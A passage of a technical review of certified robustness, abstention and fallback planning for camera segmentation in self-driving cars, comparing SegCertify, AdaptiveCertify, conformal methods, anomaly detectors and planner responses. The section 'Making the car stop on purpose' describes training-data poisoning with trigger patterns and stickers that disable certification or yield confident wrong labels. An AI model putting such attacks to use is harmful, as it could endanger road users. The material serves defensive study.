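With α = 5%, a radius r of 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the stricter target is 2.7%. Out of 500 calibration images, the quick test may then approve at most 12 that lack a certificate. At a radius of 0.75 the target falls to 0.08%, and meeting it would take more than 1,200 calibration images even with no such approvals. Zargarbashi and colleagues report no result for the basic method at that radius. A variant that runs each calibration image up to 20,000 times did reach that radius. The extra runs happen before deployment, so they don't slow down the deployed system.

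On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, the quick test approved 56% of images, compared with 70% for full smoothing, and the measured rate of false approvals was 2.3%. At a radius of 0.5 it approved 29%, compared with 55%. Approval takes one run of the network instead of 1,950, but choosing the label still takes a vote over 50 noisy copies, so the totals are 51 runs and 2,000. Another variant uses a single noisy run for both the label and the approval, but its guarantee covers a label that may differ from one run to the next. Using full smoothing only on the images the quick test rejects recovers all the approvals of full smoothing. At a radius of 0.14 this also saves more than half the runs, but the saving shrinks at larger radii, where the quick test rejects more images.

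Zargarbashi and colleagues tested image and text classification, not segmentation. To apply the method to street scenes, engineers would have to decide what counts as one error. Limiting the average share of falsely approved pixels to 5% would permit about 105,000 of them in a full Cityscapes image, easily enough to hide a pedestrian. If engineers instead counted any falsely approved pixel as an error for the whole image, the quick test might approve hardly anything. The method also has the same problem with weather. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest recalibrating on a few recent images, which is easier than with ordinary conformal prediction because nobody has to annotate them.

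The methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it guarantees | Over what | Main assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegCertify | No committed label can change to another class, with error probability at most α | Every change within R of one image | The noise follows the normal distribution | About 100 runs, roughly a minute per image |
| Lipschitz network | A radius for each pixel and a limit on how many can fail together | Every change within the budget, for one image | The layer limits survive rounding | One run, about 0.1 seconds, and a less accurate network |
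| Formal verification | The verified labels cannot change | Every change in the chosen set, for one image | The network is small enough and the verifier has no bugs | Out of memory at 5.5 to 14.8 million parameters |
| Conformal risk control | The average share of missed true pixels is at most α | Future images, on average | Future images resemble the annotated calibration images | One run, plus hundreds of annotated images |
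| Sampling-based reachability | All certified labels hold for at least 99% of random changes | Random changes to one image | Real changes follow the chosen distribution | More than 921 runs, 210 seconds per image |
| Proxy certificate | The system approves a flipped label for at most a share α of inputs | Future images, on average, each with its worst change | Future clean images resemble the calibration images | 51 runs including the label, untested on segmentation |

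## What abstention catches and what it misses

Of these guarantees, only conformal risk control refers to the true label. With the others, abstention protects a vehicle from ordinary mistakes only if the pixels without a certificate are mostly the misclassified ones. The best evidence comes from SegCertify, because researchers have measured its abstentions on annotated street scenes in good and bad conditions. Many errors end in abstention, but others keep a valid certificate, and these certified errors become more common in bad weather.

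### Unstable labels and unproven ones

SegCertify abstains on some pixels because their labels change under noise, and on others because it drew too few noisy copies to confirm a stable label. Suppose the network labels a pedestrian's pixel "person" in 90% of all possible noisy copies, and the threshold τ is 0.75. With 100 copies, the pixel needs about 98 "person" votes to be certified, which happens only about twice in a thousand attempts. With 1,000 copies, it needs only about 83% of the votes and is certified practically every time. If the network labeled the pixel "person" in only 70% of all possible copies, the share would be below the threshold, and SegCertify would abstain however many copies it drew. The planner receives the same blank in both cases, and only a second run with more copies can distinguish them.

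Fischer and colleagues isolated the unproven labels in their artificial problem with 100 components. As long as the base model's error rate stayed below 5%, every component had a true share above τ, so every abstention came from the test failing to prove this. The certified share still fell as the error rate rose, and drawing 1,000 copies instead of 100 restored almost all of it. Too few votes seems a likelier cause than the wrong first guesses they blame. When a component's true share is 0.90, 100 guessing copies almost never produce a wrong guess, but the component needs 93 votes out of 100 to pass and gets them only about a fifth of the time.

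Abstention can remain high even with many copies. Fischer and colleagues also certified point clouds, which are sets of 3D points on an object's surface. At τ = 0.95, their system abstained on 56% of points with 10,000 copies. They explain that noise can move a point onto a different part of the object, which changes its correct label.

Extra copies can also turn harmless abstentions into errors. Cohen and colleagues increased the number of copies for a smoothed classifier on ImageNet:

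| Noisy copies | Correct | Wrong | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

Abstention fell by 11 points, of which 4 became correct answers and 7 became wrong ones. The classifier had been consistently wrong on the images behind those 7 points, but the original sample was too small to reveal it. If street scenes behave similarly, using more computing time to reduce abstentions will certify more wrong labels as well as more correct ones.

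### Edges, thin objects and rare classes

Based on example images, Anani and colleagues report that SegCertify seems to abstain mostly along the borders between objects. When they separated the pixels near a border from the rest in one Cityscapes scene, they found that SegCertify also abstained on some pixels away from any border.

A blurred edge matters little on a bus, because its large interior can still receive certificates. But a pole four pixels wide has no interior, and a distant pedestrian 16 pixels wide has little or none. The overall abstention rate therefore probably understates how often the system abstains on thin or distant objects.

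Averaging over classes shows the same problem. SegCertify abstained on 7% of all Cityscapes pixels, but its average abstention rate across the 19 classes was 21%. If the six largest classes, including road, building and sky, each had a rate of 5%, the other 13 would have to average 28%. Those 13 probably include person, rider and pole.

Anani and colleagues show most of their class results only as graphs, but they report that letting the system fall back on coarser labels such as vehicle certified an additional 38% of the motorcycle pixels in ACDC, the dataset of adverse conditions. SegCertify must therefore have abstained on at least 38% of those pixels, even with 900 noisy copies.

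They also recorded which classes the network alternated between at abstained pixels, using 40 images from each dataset. On Cityscapes, the ten most common combinations included building with vegetation and building with person. The output marks both kinds of pixel simply as abstained. Confusing a hedge with a house rarely affects planning, since the car must avoid both, but a pixel that alternates between building and person may belong to someone standing in front of a wall, who could step into the road.

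### The same network in snow, rain, fog and darkness

ACDC has the same 19 classes as Cityscapes, but its images show snow, rain, fog and night. Anani and colleagues deliberately used a network trained only on Cityscapes, so the experiment tests how the model handles these conditions without retraining. They report results for SegCertify at σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75 in both the main text and the appendix. The main text uses a stricter error limit, but that doesn't explain why the uncertified network's scores differ too, so the images or the counting must also have differed.

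In the table below, the "certified but wrong" rows are what remains after subtracting the other two rates from 100%.

| | Cityscapes, appendix | Cityscapes, main text | ACDC, appendix | ACDC, main text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified and correct | 89% | 88% | 67% | 54% |
| Abstention | 7% | 10% | 21% | 35% |
| Certified but wrong | 4% | 2% | 12% | 11% |
| Class average: certified and correct | 65% | 54% | 39% | 25% |
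| Class average: abstention | 21% | 38% | 37% | 60% |
| Class average: certified but wrong | 14% | 8% | 24% | 15% |

In the appendix results, the share of pixels that are certified and correct falls by 22 points in bad conditions. Abstentions account for 14 of those points and certified errors for the other 8. In the main text, abstentions account for 25 of 34 points. Abstention is therefore useful, since it catches roughly two thirds to three quarters of the additional failures, but the rest reach the planner with a valid certificate.

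Certified labels are therefore much less trustworthy in bad weather. According to the appendix figures, about one certified label in 23 is wrong on Cityscapes and about one in seven on ACDC. The output doesn't show this change, because the certificates are just as valid in fog as in sunshine. The class averages are worse. On ACDC, 63% of an average class's pixels have a certified label. That label is wrong for 24% of the class's pixels, or more than a third of the certified ones.

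The subtraction is exact only if both rates refer to the same pixels. Cityscapes images contain areas that belong to none of the 19 classes, such as the recording car's own bonnet, and Anani and colleagues do not say how they count them. Fischer and colleagues probably include these areas in their abstention rate but leave them out of their accuracy. Their ordinary network scored 97%, so they can hardly have counted these areas as errors. With their additional training penalty, 88% of pixels were certified and correct and the system abstained on 12%. If both rates covered the same pixels, there would be practically no certified errors, which is hard to believe for a model with an mIoU of 63%.

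If Anani and colleagues counted the same way, the true share of certified errors is probably higher than the table shows. Suppose a tenth of the pixels are unscored and the system abstains on 40% of those. An overall abstention rate of 7% would then be only 3.3% on the scored pixels, and the share of certified errors on Cityscapes would rise from 4% to about 8%. The class averages should not have this problem, because they start from pixels whose true class is known.

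### When a low abstention rate is a bad sign

An operator could treat a rise in the abstention rate as a warning, which works for the change from Cityscapes to ACDC but fails when inputs are far beyond what the network can handle. The table shows the results of adding more noise than the network could handle. The ACDC figures come from the appendix to Anani and colleagues' paper, whose network had been trained at σ = 0.25. The face figures come from Niazi and colleagues, who applied uniform noise to a network that had not been trained on noise.

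| Images | σ | Abstention | Certified and correct | Certified but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.25 | 21% | 67% | 12% |
| ACDC | 0.33 | 27% | 57% | 16% |
| ACDC | 0.50 | 26% | 25% | 49% |
| Faces | 0.50 | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Faces | 1.00 | 9% | 27% | 64% |

On ACDC, raising σ from 0.33 to 0.50 barely changes the abstention rate but triples certified errors, to about half of all pixels. On the faces, abstention falls from 40% to 9%, but certified mIoU also falls, from 5.4% to 2.1%. Niazi and colleagues call this prediction collapse. Under moderate noise, the network's labels vary from copy to copy, so the votes split and the system abstains. Extreme noise hides almost all of the picture, and the network predicts the same few labels every time, so the votes agree and the certificates are valid.

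No engineer would choose such a setting after testing it on annotated images. But on the road, a failing sensor or a nearly black night scene, for example, could have the same effect on a setting that used to work. Tracking which labels the system certifies would probably be a better check than the abstention rate, since it is suspicious if the certified poles, signs and people all disappear from a street at once.

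### Softmax confidence and selective prediction

Ordinary segmentation networks already provide a warning signal that takes less computation than certified abstention. Their last step, softmax, turns the scores at each pixel into one number per class, and these numbers add up to 1. If the highest number is close to 1, the network's confidence counts as high.

A network's confidence in a label is not a reliable sign of whether the label is stable under noise. If the network gives a pixel 0.55 for car and 0.45 for truck on every noisy copy, SegCertify certifies the pixel as car despite the low confidence, because every vote is for car. If the network gives 0.99 for road on the clean image but its answer changes under noise, SegCertify abstains. An attacker can also raise the confidence of a wrong label, since an ordinary network has no useful limit on how fast its scores change as the input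 changes.

Landgraf and Ulrich (2026), in *The Impact of CutMix on Reliability and Robustness in Semantic Segmentation*, measured how well softmax values flag errors on Cityscapes. For each pixel they computed the entropy, H = −Σ p log p, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. They called a pixel uncertain if its entropy was above the median for its image. They trained six networks with and without CutMix, which pastes pieces of other images into the training images. Across these networks, the entropy test flagged 71% to 85% of the wrong pixels, and CutMix raised the percentage for five of the six.

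Random flags would catch 50% of the errors at this threshold, because a threshold at the median flags half of every image. No planner can treat half the street as unknown. Landgraf and Ulrich also report that 90% to 95% of the "certain" pixels were correct. Combined with the share of errors caught, this implies that 16% to 18% of all pixels were wrong. Networks of this kind normally get about 5% wrong, so the error count probably includes areas outside the 19 classes.

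In selective prediction, a model answers only when some signal, usually its confidence, exceeds a threshold. Engineers choose the threshold on annotated images to keep the error rate among the answers low. SegCertify was not designed to control how often its answers are wrong. On Cityscapes, it answers on 93% of pixels and gets about 4% of those answers wrong.

In the tests of Fischer and colleagues, an ordinary HRNet, which has no certificates and never abstains, got only 3% of all pixels wrong. By subtraction, SegCertify's certified errors on the same 100 images were 1% at full scale, 3% with several scales combined and 6% at half scale, and these figures are probably too low because of the counting problem. Many of the errors that abstention catches may therefore exist only because the network had to learn to work under heavy noise. An engineer concerned only with ordinary mistakes has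 little reason to choose smoothing over a good network with a confidence threshold. The reason to use smoothing is that it can give guarantees against attacks, which a confidence threshold cannot.

### A fallen load that looks like road

Suppose a grey tarpaulin has slid off a lorry and lies in the lane with something solid underneath it. The network has no class for it and must assign one of its 19 classes to every pixel. If the labels alternate between road, car and fence from copy to copy, SegCertify abstains and the planner at least receives an unlabelled region. If the labels are consistently car, they are wrong but the vehicle still avoids the object. But if the network labels the tarpaulin road in all 100 copies, the pixels pass the test easily and receive a valid certificate. Drawing more copies or raising τ would only confirm the result.

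Smoothing may make a tarpaulin more likely to be certified as road. Noise with σ = 0.25 changes a typical colour value by about 64 of the 255 levels. This hides faint texture and weak edges, which may be all that distinguishes the tarpaulin from asphalt. Running the network at half scale removes more detail. This mechanism is plausible, but the Cityscapes benchmark cannot test it because it does not penalise a certified road label on a tarpaulin. Fischer and colleagues saw abstentions on ignored classes, which suggests that unfamiliar things often produce unstable labels, but an ignored object such as a car's bonnet is a much easier case than one that resembles the road.

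Detecting such objects is its own research field, usually called anomaly segmentation. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, an anomaly is absent from the training data, while an ordinary obstacle may well appear in it. A detector scores every pixel by how poorly it fits all the known classes.

PixOOD, which led one benchmark in mid-2026, shows how this can work without any examples of unknown objects. De Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, describe its steps:

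1. A large pre-trained vision network turns each small patch of the image, 14 by 14 pixels in one version, into a list of numbers.
2. For each class, the software computes two values: the network's score for that class, and the distance to the nearest of 1,000 typical patches of that class from the training images.
3. It compares the two values with those of normal patches of the class and converts the result into a number between 0 and 1, where a high number means a good fit.
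4. The anomaly score is 1 minus the best fit over all classes, so a patch scores high only if it fits none of them.

Researchers mostly report two measures. Average precision summarises the share of flagged pixels that belong to unknown objects as the threshold varies, and 100% is perfect. The false positive rate at 95% recall is the share of normal pixels that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the pixels in unknown objects.

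| Test | Detector | Average precision | False positives at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes, inserted objects | Softmax confidence | 27% | 23% |
| Fishyscapes, inserted objects | RPL | 92% | 0.9% |
| Fishyscapes, real road hazards | Softmax confidence | 40% | 10% |
| Fishyscapes, real road hazards | RPL | 71% | 2.5% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | Query-guided polygons with CLIP | 93% | 2.9% |
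| LostAndFound, road area only | PixOOD, small version | 87% | 1.8% |
| LostAndFound, whole image | PixOOD, small version | 0.2% | 70% |

In the Fishyscapes figures, which come from *OoDDINO* (2025), softmax confidence is a poor detector of unknown objects, which fits the tarpaulin example. RPL is the dedicated detector that OoDDINO builds on. The SegmentMeIfYouCan result comes from *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026), whose method needs no retraining. Methods trained with objects from other photographs as stand-ins for unknown objects still perform best overall.

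The last two rows need the most attention. Benchmarks such as LostAndFound normally score only the road and pavement, where PixOOD does well. When de Martino and colleagues scored the entire image, false alarms on buildings, trees and other surroundings swamped the real detections. A vehicle could limit the detector to the road area, but it would need another system to find that area, and an error by that system could exclude the object. Even within the road area, a false positive rate of 1.8% amounts to about 12,700 wrongly flagged pixels per frame if road and pavement fill a third of a two-megapixel image.

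Detectors run much faster than smoothing. De Martino and colleagues ran PixOOD in 13 milliseconds per frame on an embedded computer of the kind a vehicle might carry, while SegCertify takes a minute or more per frame on a desktop graphics card. But they measured that speed on images shrunk to 640 pixels on the longer side, and accuracy on LostAndFound at full resolution. When they scored whole images at 640 pixels, on railway scenes with inserted obstacles, the same type of network had an average precision of 40%, with 37% false positives.

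A detector could therefore catch the tarpaulin, but it would also raise false alarms. It would probably not help with the fallen man from the opening section, whose pixels the model labelled as road. People are a known class, so if his patches resemble typical patches of people, the anomaly score is low even though the segmentation is wrong. The detector's output also has no certificate, so an attacker may be able to suppress it.

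### Failure modes

| Failure | Does abstention catch it? | Evidence or reason |
|---|---|---|
| An attack within R tries to swap one committed label for another | Caught, up to the error probability α | The smoothing theorem |
| The label alternates between classes, as at edges or for a person in front of a wall | Caught, but the planner doesn't learn which classes are involved | In example images, abstentions fall mostly at object borders |
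| The label is stable but the copies are too few to prove it | Abstention, which hides some correct labels and some steady errors | On ImageNet, 4 of 11 resolved points were correct and 7 wrong |
| Snow, rain, fog or darkness causes new errors | Partly caught | Abstention absorbs about two thirds to three quarters of the lost accuracy |
| The network mislabels pixels of a rare or thin class | Partly caught | Class averages on Cityscapes: 21% abstention, 14% certified but wrong |
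| An unknown object lies on the road | Caught if its label alternates, missed if the network steadily labels it road | A separate detector may find it, with false alarms |
| The network steadily mislabels a known object, such as a fallen man labelled road | Missed | The votes agree, so the certificate is valid |
| The network collapses and gives the same few labels everywhere | Missed, and abstention may even fall | On faces, abstention fell from 40% to 9% as certified errors rose from 33% to 64% |

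## What a vehicle can do where the model abstains

An abstention removes a doubtful label, but the car is still moving and the planner still has to choose a path. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, divide the possible fallbacks into two groups. Some keep the system running on worse information, and others give up part of the service, as when a car stops because its obstacle detection has failed. For a region of abstained pixels in a street scene, a vehicle has four main options:

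| Response | When it is safe | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the region as an obstacle | There is room to pass or stop, and whatever is there stays where it is | Detours, narrowed lanes and needless stops |
| Give it a coarser label | Every class under that label calls for the same manoeuvre | Lost detail, such as whether the object can move |
| Consult other sensors or earlier frames | They can detect this hazard at this distance, and do not fail for the same reason as the camera | Extra hardware or a delay |
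| Slow down, then hand over or stop | There is time to brake, traffic behind can react, and the car can safely stand there | Blocked roads, rear-end collisions and operators' time |

### A roofline and a lane

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h. In one camera image, the model abstains on a strip along a roofline, 1,000 pixels long and 5 high. In another, it abstains on something in the lane 20 metres ahead that is one metre wide and half a metre high, and covers 100 by 50 pixels. Both images have 5,000 abstained pixels, or 0.24% of a full Cityscapes image.

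The planner can ignore the roofline because the car will never drive there, but the region in the lane is an emergency. With a half-second delay and firm braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs about 23 metres to stop. If it only brakes, it will still reach the object at a little over 20 km/h.

At 80 metres, the same object would cover only about 310 pixels, and the car would have about four seconds to look again before it had to brake. An abstention rate is therefore a poor measure of danger, which depends on whether the region lies in the car's path and whether it is nearer than the car's stopping distance. Published abstention rates, whether for whole images or single classes, do not include this information.

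### Treating the region as an obstacle

The planner's safety margins determine how much road this response makes unavailable. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) examined how Apollo, an open-source driving system, checks whether a lane is clear. The code takes the lane's width and excludes any space within 0.4 metres of a stationary object on either side. If the remaining width is less than the car's 2.11 metres, it treats the lane as blocked. If a 2.7-metre lane has a cardboard box just outside each edge, the code calculates a clear width of 1.9 metres and the car stops, although it would fit between the boxes with about 30 centimetres to spare on each side.

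Abstained pixels could have the same effect on an empty street, because a kerb is a border between classes. On 100 Cityscapes images, Anani and colleagues found that SegCertify abstained on 19.3% of the pixels near a border and 5.1% of the others. If the planner treated a thin strip of abstentions along each kerb as solid, it could classify a narrow lane as blocked. An engineer could reduce the margin next to kerbs, but pedestrians stand there before crossing.

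### How AdaptiveCertify finds a coarser label

Many abstentions occur because the network alternates between two similar classes. AdaptiveCertify, a method by Anani and colleagues, tries to certify a label that covers both. It uses a hierarchy built on the 19 Cityscapes classes, in which each class or group has at most one parent. For example, bus belongs to vehicle, and vehicle belongs to dynamic obstacle. Person and rider together form human.

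The method works as follows:

1. Run the network on n₀ noisy copies, ten in the settings used for tuning, and average its softmax values at each pixel.
2. Take the gap between the two highest averages. A large gap keeps the pixel at the finest level, and a small one moves it to a coarser level.
3. Run the network on n fresh copies. Replace each label with the group that contains it at the pixel's assigned level, and count the votes.
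4. Apply SegCertify's binomial test, with the Bonferroni correction, to the group's votes. If the group passes, certify it at the same radius as before. Otherwise abstain.

Suppose a pixel averages 0.50 for "car" and 0.38 for "truck" over the ten copies. The gap of 0.12 is small, so the method tests the broader label "vehicle". In 100 fresh copies, the model labels the pixel "car" 57 times, "truck" 41 times and "building" twice. A label needs 98 votes to pass at τ = 0.75, so SegCertify, which tests "car", would abstain. "Vehicle" passes because the car and truck votes add up to 98.

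The copies in step 3 must be fresh for the same reason as in SegCertify, and the method needs no more runs of the network than SegCertify does.

With the same noisy copies, AdaptiveCertify never abstains more often than SegCertify, because a group has at least as many votes as any class in it. But it can make a label needlessly vague. If a pixel scores 0.55 for car and 0.45 for truck on every copy, SegCertify would certify it as car, while AdaptiveCertify would reduce the label to vehicle because of the small gap in step 2.

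As with SegCertify, an attacker within the radius may be able to turn a certified label into an abstention. With AdaptiveCertify, the attacker could also change the gap and therefore the level, moving the label from car to vehicle. The labels certified before and after the attack still cannot contradict each other. Both the original group and any newly certified group have more than half the votes on the altered image, so they must overlap. In this hierarchy, that means one contains the other.

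### Certified information gain

Counting every coarse label as fully correct would reward a system that labelled the whole image "everything". Anani and colleagues therefore score each pixel by how much its label narrows down the 19 classes. A pixel with a correct certified label that covers G classes scores

(log 19 − log G) / log 19.

The certified information gain (CIG) is the average score over all pixels, with abstentions and wrong labels scoring zero. A correct "person" label covers one class (G = 1) and scores 1. A correct "human" label covers two classes and scores 1 − log 2/log 19, or about 0.76. A correct label covering six classes scores 0.39. If 90 of 100 pixels have correct fine labels, 5 are correctly labelled "human" and 5 are wrong or abstained, the CIG is (90 + 5 × 0.76)/100 = 0.94.

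On 200 Cityscapes images, the method had these results:

| Setting | SegCertify: abstention | AdaptiveCertify: abstention | SegCertify: CIG | AdaptiveCertify: CIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25, τ = 0.75, 100 copies | 7% | 5% | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| σ = 0.50, τ = 0.95, 500 copies | 39% | 28% | 0.36 | 0.40 |

The second row is the hardest setting Anani and colleagues tested. Abstention fell by 11 points but CIG rose by only 4, so many of the new labels must have been very coarse or wrong. In the first setting, the class-averaged abstention rate fell from 21% to 16%, which suggests that rare classes benefited too. The gains in CIG may be slightly overstated, because they chose the thresholds for step 2 on the first 100 test images, which were among the 200 they reported on.

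### Which coarse labels are good enough for driving

A planner loses little when the label "vehicle" replaces "car" or "truck". Cars and trucks both take up a lane and may start moving, and the self-driving car must avoid them both. The planner does lose some information about length and braking, and because "vehicle" also covers motorcycles, it should allow for their less predictable movements.

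It is harder to plan when the model cannot tell a person from a building. The hierarchy groups both under "obstacle", so the car can avoid the region but has no warning that it may move. Suppose someone is standing against a wall, one metre from the lane and 30 metres ahead. At 50 km/h the car arrives in 2.2 seconds. In that time a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 3 metres and could be in the middle of the lane. A planner that treats the region as part of the wall leaves no margin for this. If it assumes that every "obstacle" can walk, it has to drive very slowly past houses.

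*RA-Nav* (2026), a navigation system for aerial robots, uses a separate risk function for each category of obstacle, and for moving obstacles the risk depends on their velocity. Such a planner could not determine which function to use if it had only the label "obstacle" instead of the finer one.

In practice, AdaptiveCertify would probably abstain on the person against the wall. Anani and colleagues list the Cityscapes thresholds as 0, 0 and 0.25. If these run from the coarsest level to the finest, a gap below 0.25 moves a pixel up one level, and practically no pixel reaches "obstacle", two levels further up. The tuning therefore avoids a vague label, but the planner gets no indication that something is there in the case where that information matters most.

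The clearest case for keeping an abstention is when a pixel could be road or pavement. A shared label such as "ground" would be correct and easy to certify, but it would not show whether the car may drive there. The Cityscapes hierarchy avoids this by giving road no coarser group, so AdaptiveCertify treats road exactly as SegCertify does. CIG would not have revealed the problem, because it depends only on how many classes a label merges. A group containing only road and pavement would score 0.76, the same as the "human" group. A score for driving would have to penalise merging classes that require different manoeuvres.

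### Asking other sensors

Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, can often detect whether something solid stands in a region where the camera model abstains. Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024), in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, built a monitor on this principle. It calculates a zone around the car from its speed, steering angle, size and braking ability. It then compares the objects that a camera network and a lidar network detect in the zone, and raises a fault if the results differ by more than set thresholds. It ignores disagreements outside the zone, which is the right way to treat the roofline. Their evaluation used predefined scenarios with a model car in a laboratory, so it provides little evidence of how often the monitor would raise false alarms on a street. The monitor also cannot detect an object that both networks miss.

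*Perception Simplex* (2022) uses a conventional lidar algorithm whose behaviour engineers can verify, instead of a second neural network. The algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings. With invented values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.1 metres, detection of a load 0.4 metres high is guaranteed only within 30 metres. A car at 50 km/h can stop within that distance because it needs 23 metres, but a car at 80 km/h needs about 52, so the guarantee sets a maximum speed. The guarantee covers whether an obstacle exists but not what it is, and it does not cover hazards that have no height, such as flood water.

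When this system finds a dangerous obstacle that the main software has missed, it can only bring the car to a full stop. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) adds a replanning step. If a planned action fails the safety check, the checker sends the violated limits back to the main software, which plans again. The car follows the new plan if it passes, and otherwise falls back on an action already verified as safe. Bansal and colleagues prove that the chosen action is always safe if the check never approves an unsafe one, a safe fallback always exists, and the equipment operates within its stated limits. If the model abstains on a region in the lane, the car could steer around whatever the lidar has found there instead of stopping behind it.

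If the model labelled the region in a recent frame, the planner can carry that label forward, adjusted for the car's movement, without extra hardware. But a certificate for one frame does not cover the next, and something may have fallen there since the region was labelled "road". Waiting for later frames helps only if the abstention is brief. Even with the fast Lipschitz network, a car at 50 km/h travels about 4.2 metres in three more frames.

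### Slowing down, handing over and stopping

Slowing down is usually the best first response, because it shortens the stopping distance and gives the sensors more time. Handing over control requires someone who is available and can respond in time. Aslam and colleagues point out that highly automated vehicles cannot rely on a driver, and that a car at motorway speed may be unable to reach a safe state immediately. If a remote operator needs five seconds to understand the scene, a car at 50 km/h travels 69 metres in that time, so the operator is too late for anything closer unless the car has already braked.

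Remote help can also run out when many cars need it at once. If each of 1,000 cars requests help once in ten hours and each request takes three minutes, five constantly busy operators can handle the average load. If a storm makes every car request help once an hour, the fleet needs 50 operators. Help can fail even when it is available. Wan and colleagues describe a Waymo car that stopped at traffic cones that were not blocking its way. It requested remote help twice, which made matters worse and delayed the trip by more than ten minutes.

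San Francisco had several such problems in 2026. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026), dozens of Waymo robotaxis got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and had to be towed. Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* that during a November storm, a Waymo robotaxi stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few passable lanes. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that the company suspended service in the city after several cars caused traffic jams.

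The same company's cars have also made the opposite error. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* mentions a recall earlier in 2026 over a flaw that let them drive through flooded roads. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes a second recall, which followed because cars had driven past ramp-closure signs into those zones. In *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, Sinkewicz (2026) reported two more in November, over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control.

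None of these reports links an incident to pixel labels or abstentions, or gives rates per kilometre. They do show that the same hazard can expose a company to both errors. A car that drives into flood water endangers its passengers, and one that stops short of it may block the road for everyone else.

A simple calculation shows how the balance depends on the place. Let p be the probability that an abstained region in the lane hides a real hazard, H the cost of hitting it and S the cost of a needless stop. Stopping is worthwhile if pH is greater than (1 − p)S, which means

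p > S / (H + S).

If hitting the hazard is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever p, the probability that the hazard is there, is above 0.1%. At that threshold, 999 stops in 1,000 would be needless. On a fast road, where the car behind may run into it, a needless stop might be 50 times as bad as it is elsewhere, which raises the threshold to about 5%. Engineers therefore cannot choose one abstention threshold for every road. They also need an estimate of p, which a certificate does not provide.

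### Making the car stop on purpose

If the planner brakes for every abstention in the car's lane, an attacker can stop the car by removing a certificate, without changing any label.

Lorenz and colleagues studied a more powerful version, in which the attacker interferes with training. They added a few images containing a small pattern, the trigger, and labeled them at random. The network never learns a stable answer for the trigger, so certification tends to fail whenever the pattern appears, while results on ordinary images barely change. Poisoning 1% of the training data could lower the share of certifiable predictions by up to 95 percentage points. A stronger attacker, such as a supplier who trains the network, can build in the weakness directly. In one test on handwritten digits, predictions could be certified for 95.6% of ordinary images but only 10.5% of images with the trigger, a 4-by-4-pixel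 white square.

They also tested the attack on German traffic signs. In their example, an inconspicuous sticker on a sign makes the car's software abstain and ask the driver to take over. All the tests used whole-image classification, so the effect on street segmentation is unknown. A network that abstained only near the sticker would do less harm if the planner took into account where it abstained.

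Poisoning can also have the opposite effect. At the largest perturbation tested, one network trained for provable robustness was still certified on 93.6% of the images with the trigger. But the average accuracy of such networks on those images was only 8.8%, so most of the certificates were probably for wrong labels, and a car would receive no warning.

An attacker may be able to disrupt a self-driving car without interfering with its perception system. Wan and colleagues searched three planners from Apollo and Autoware for situations where harmless objects make the car too cautious, and found nine flaws. Seven could stop the car permanently, one could prevent it from reaching its destination in another way, and one could trigger an emergency stop. In simulation, boxes or parked bicycles entirely off the road halted a car on an empty street. Better certificates would not fix these flaws,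 because the planner responds too cautiously to objects that the car has perceived correctly.

### Planners that accept unknown regions

A planner can avoid some needless stops by checking whether the unknown region affects its decision. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, SIGMA, that does this. It generates several plausible versions of the scene, varying what an uncertain object is and where its edges lie, and plans a path for each. It scores the paths on a combination of length, time, smoothness and collision risk. If the best path is much the same in every version, the uncertainty does not matter. If identifying the object would probably lead to a much better path, for instance because a supposed obstacle is forcing a long detour, the car queries a larger vision model over the network, while the onboard planner stays in control.

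In the CARLA simulator, SIGMA made half as many unnecessary requests as a system that consulted the larger model at fixed intervals. It also improved the rate of successful trips by more than 6% and shortened trips among moving obstacles by up to 26.2%. The approach suits abstained regions because the roofline would never trigger a request. However, it depends on the versions it considers, and if none of them includes a person in front of the wall, the planner won't slow down for one. If the network connection is slow or missing, the car has only the other responses.

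Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues (2025) plan paths for robots that must keep different distances from different classes of object in *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps*. They use conformal prediction to measure the uncertainty of the labels in a map that the robot builds as it moves, and plan paths that complete the task with a probability the user chooses. They report higher success rates than competing planners. For a car, a set of possible labels such as "person or building" would be more useful than a blank or the label "obstacle", since the planner could keep the distance that a person requires. As with other conformal guarantees, though, the chosen probability holds only on average over many runs.

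## Which changes to the image a certificate covers

A certified label is guaranteed only for image changes within the certificate's perturbation set. If rain on the lens changes the image by more than the set allows, the guarantee does not apply to the label the planner receives. A useful set must include the changes that happen on roads and exclude those that alter the correct label. Most certificates for street scenes use an l2 ball, which easily excludes changes that alter the correct label but includes few of those that happen on roads.

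### The radius in grey levels

The meaning of a radius depends on the scale of the colour values. Massena and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 1. SegCertify's radii almost certainly use the same scale, since noise of 0.25 would be invisible on a scale from 0 to 255. On the 0-to-1 scale, one grey level, the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image, is 1/255, or about 0.004.

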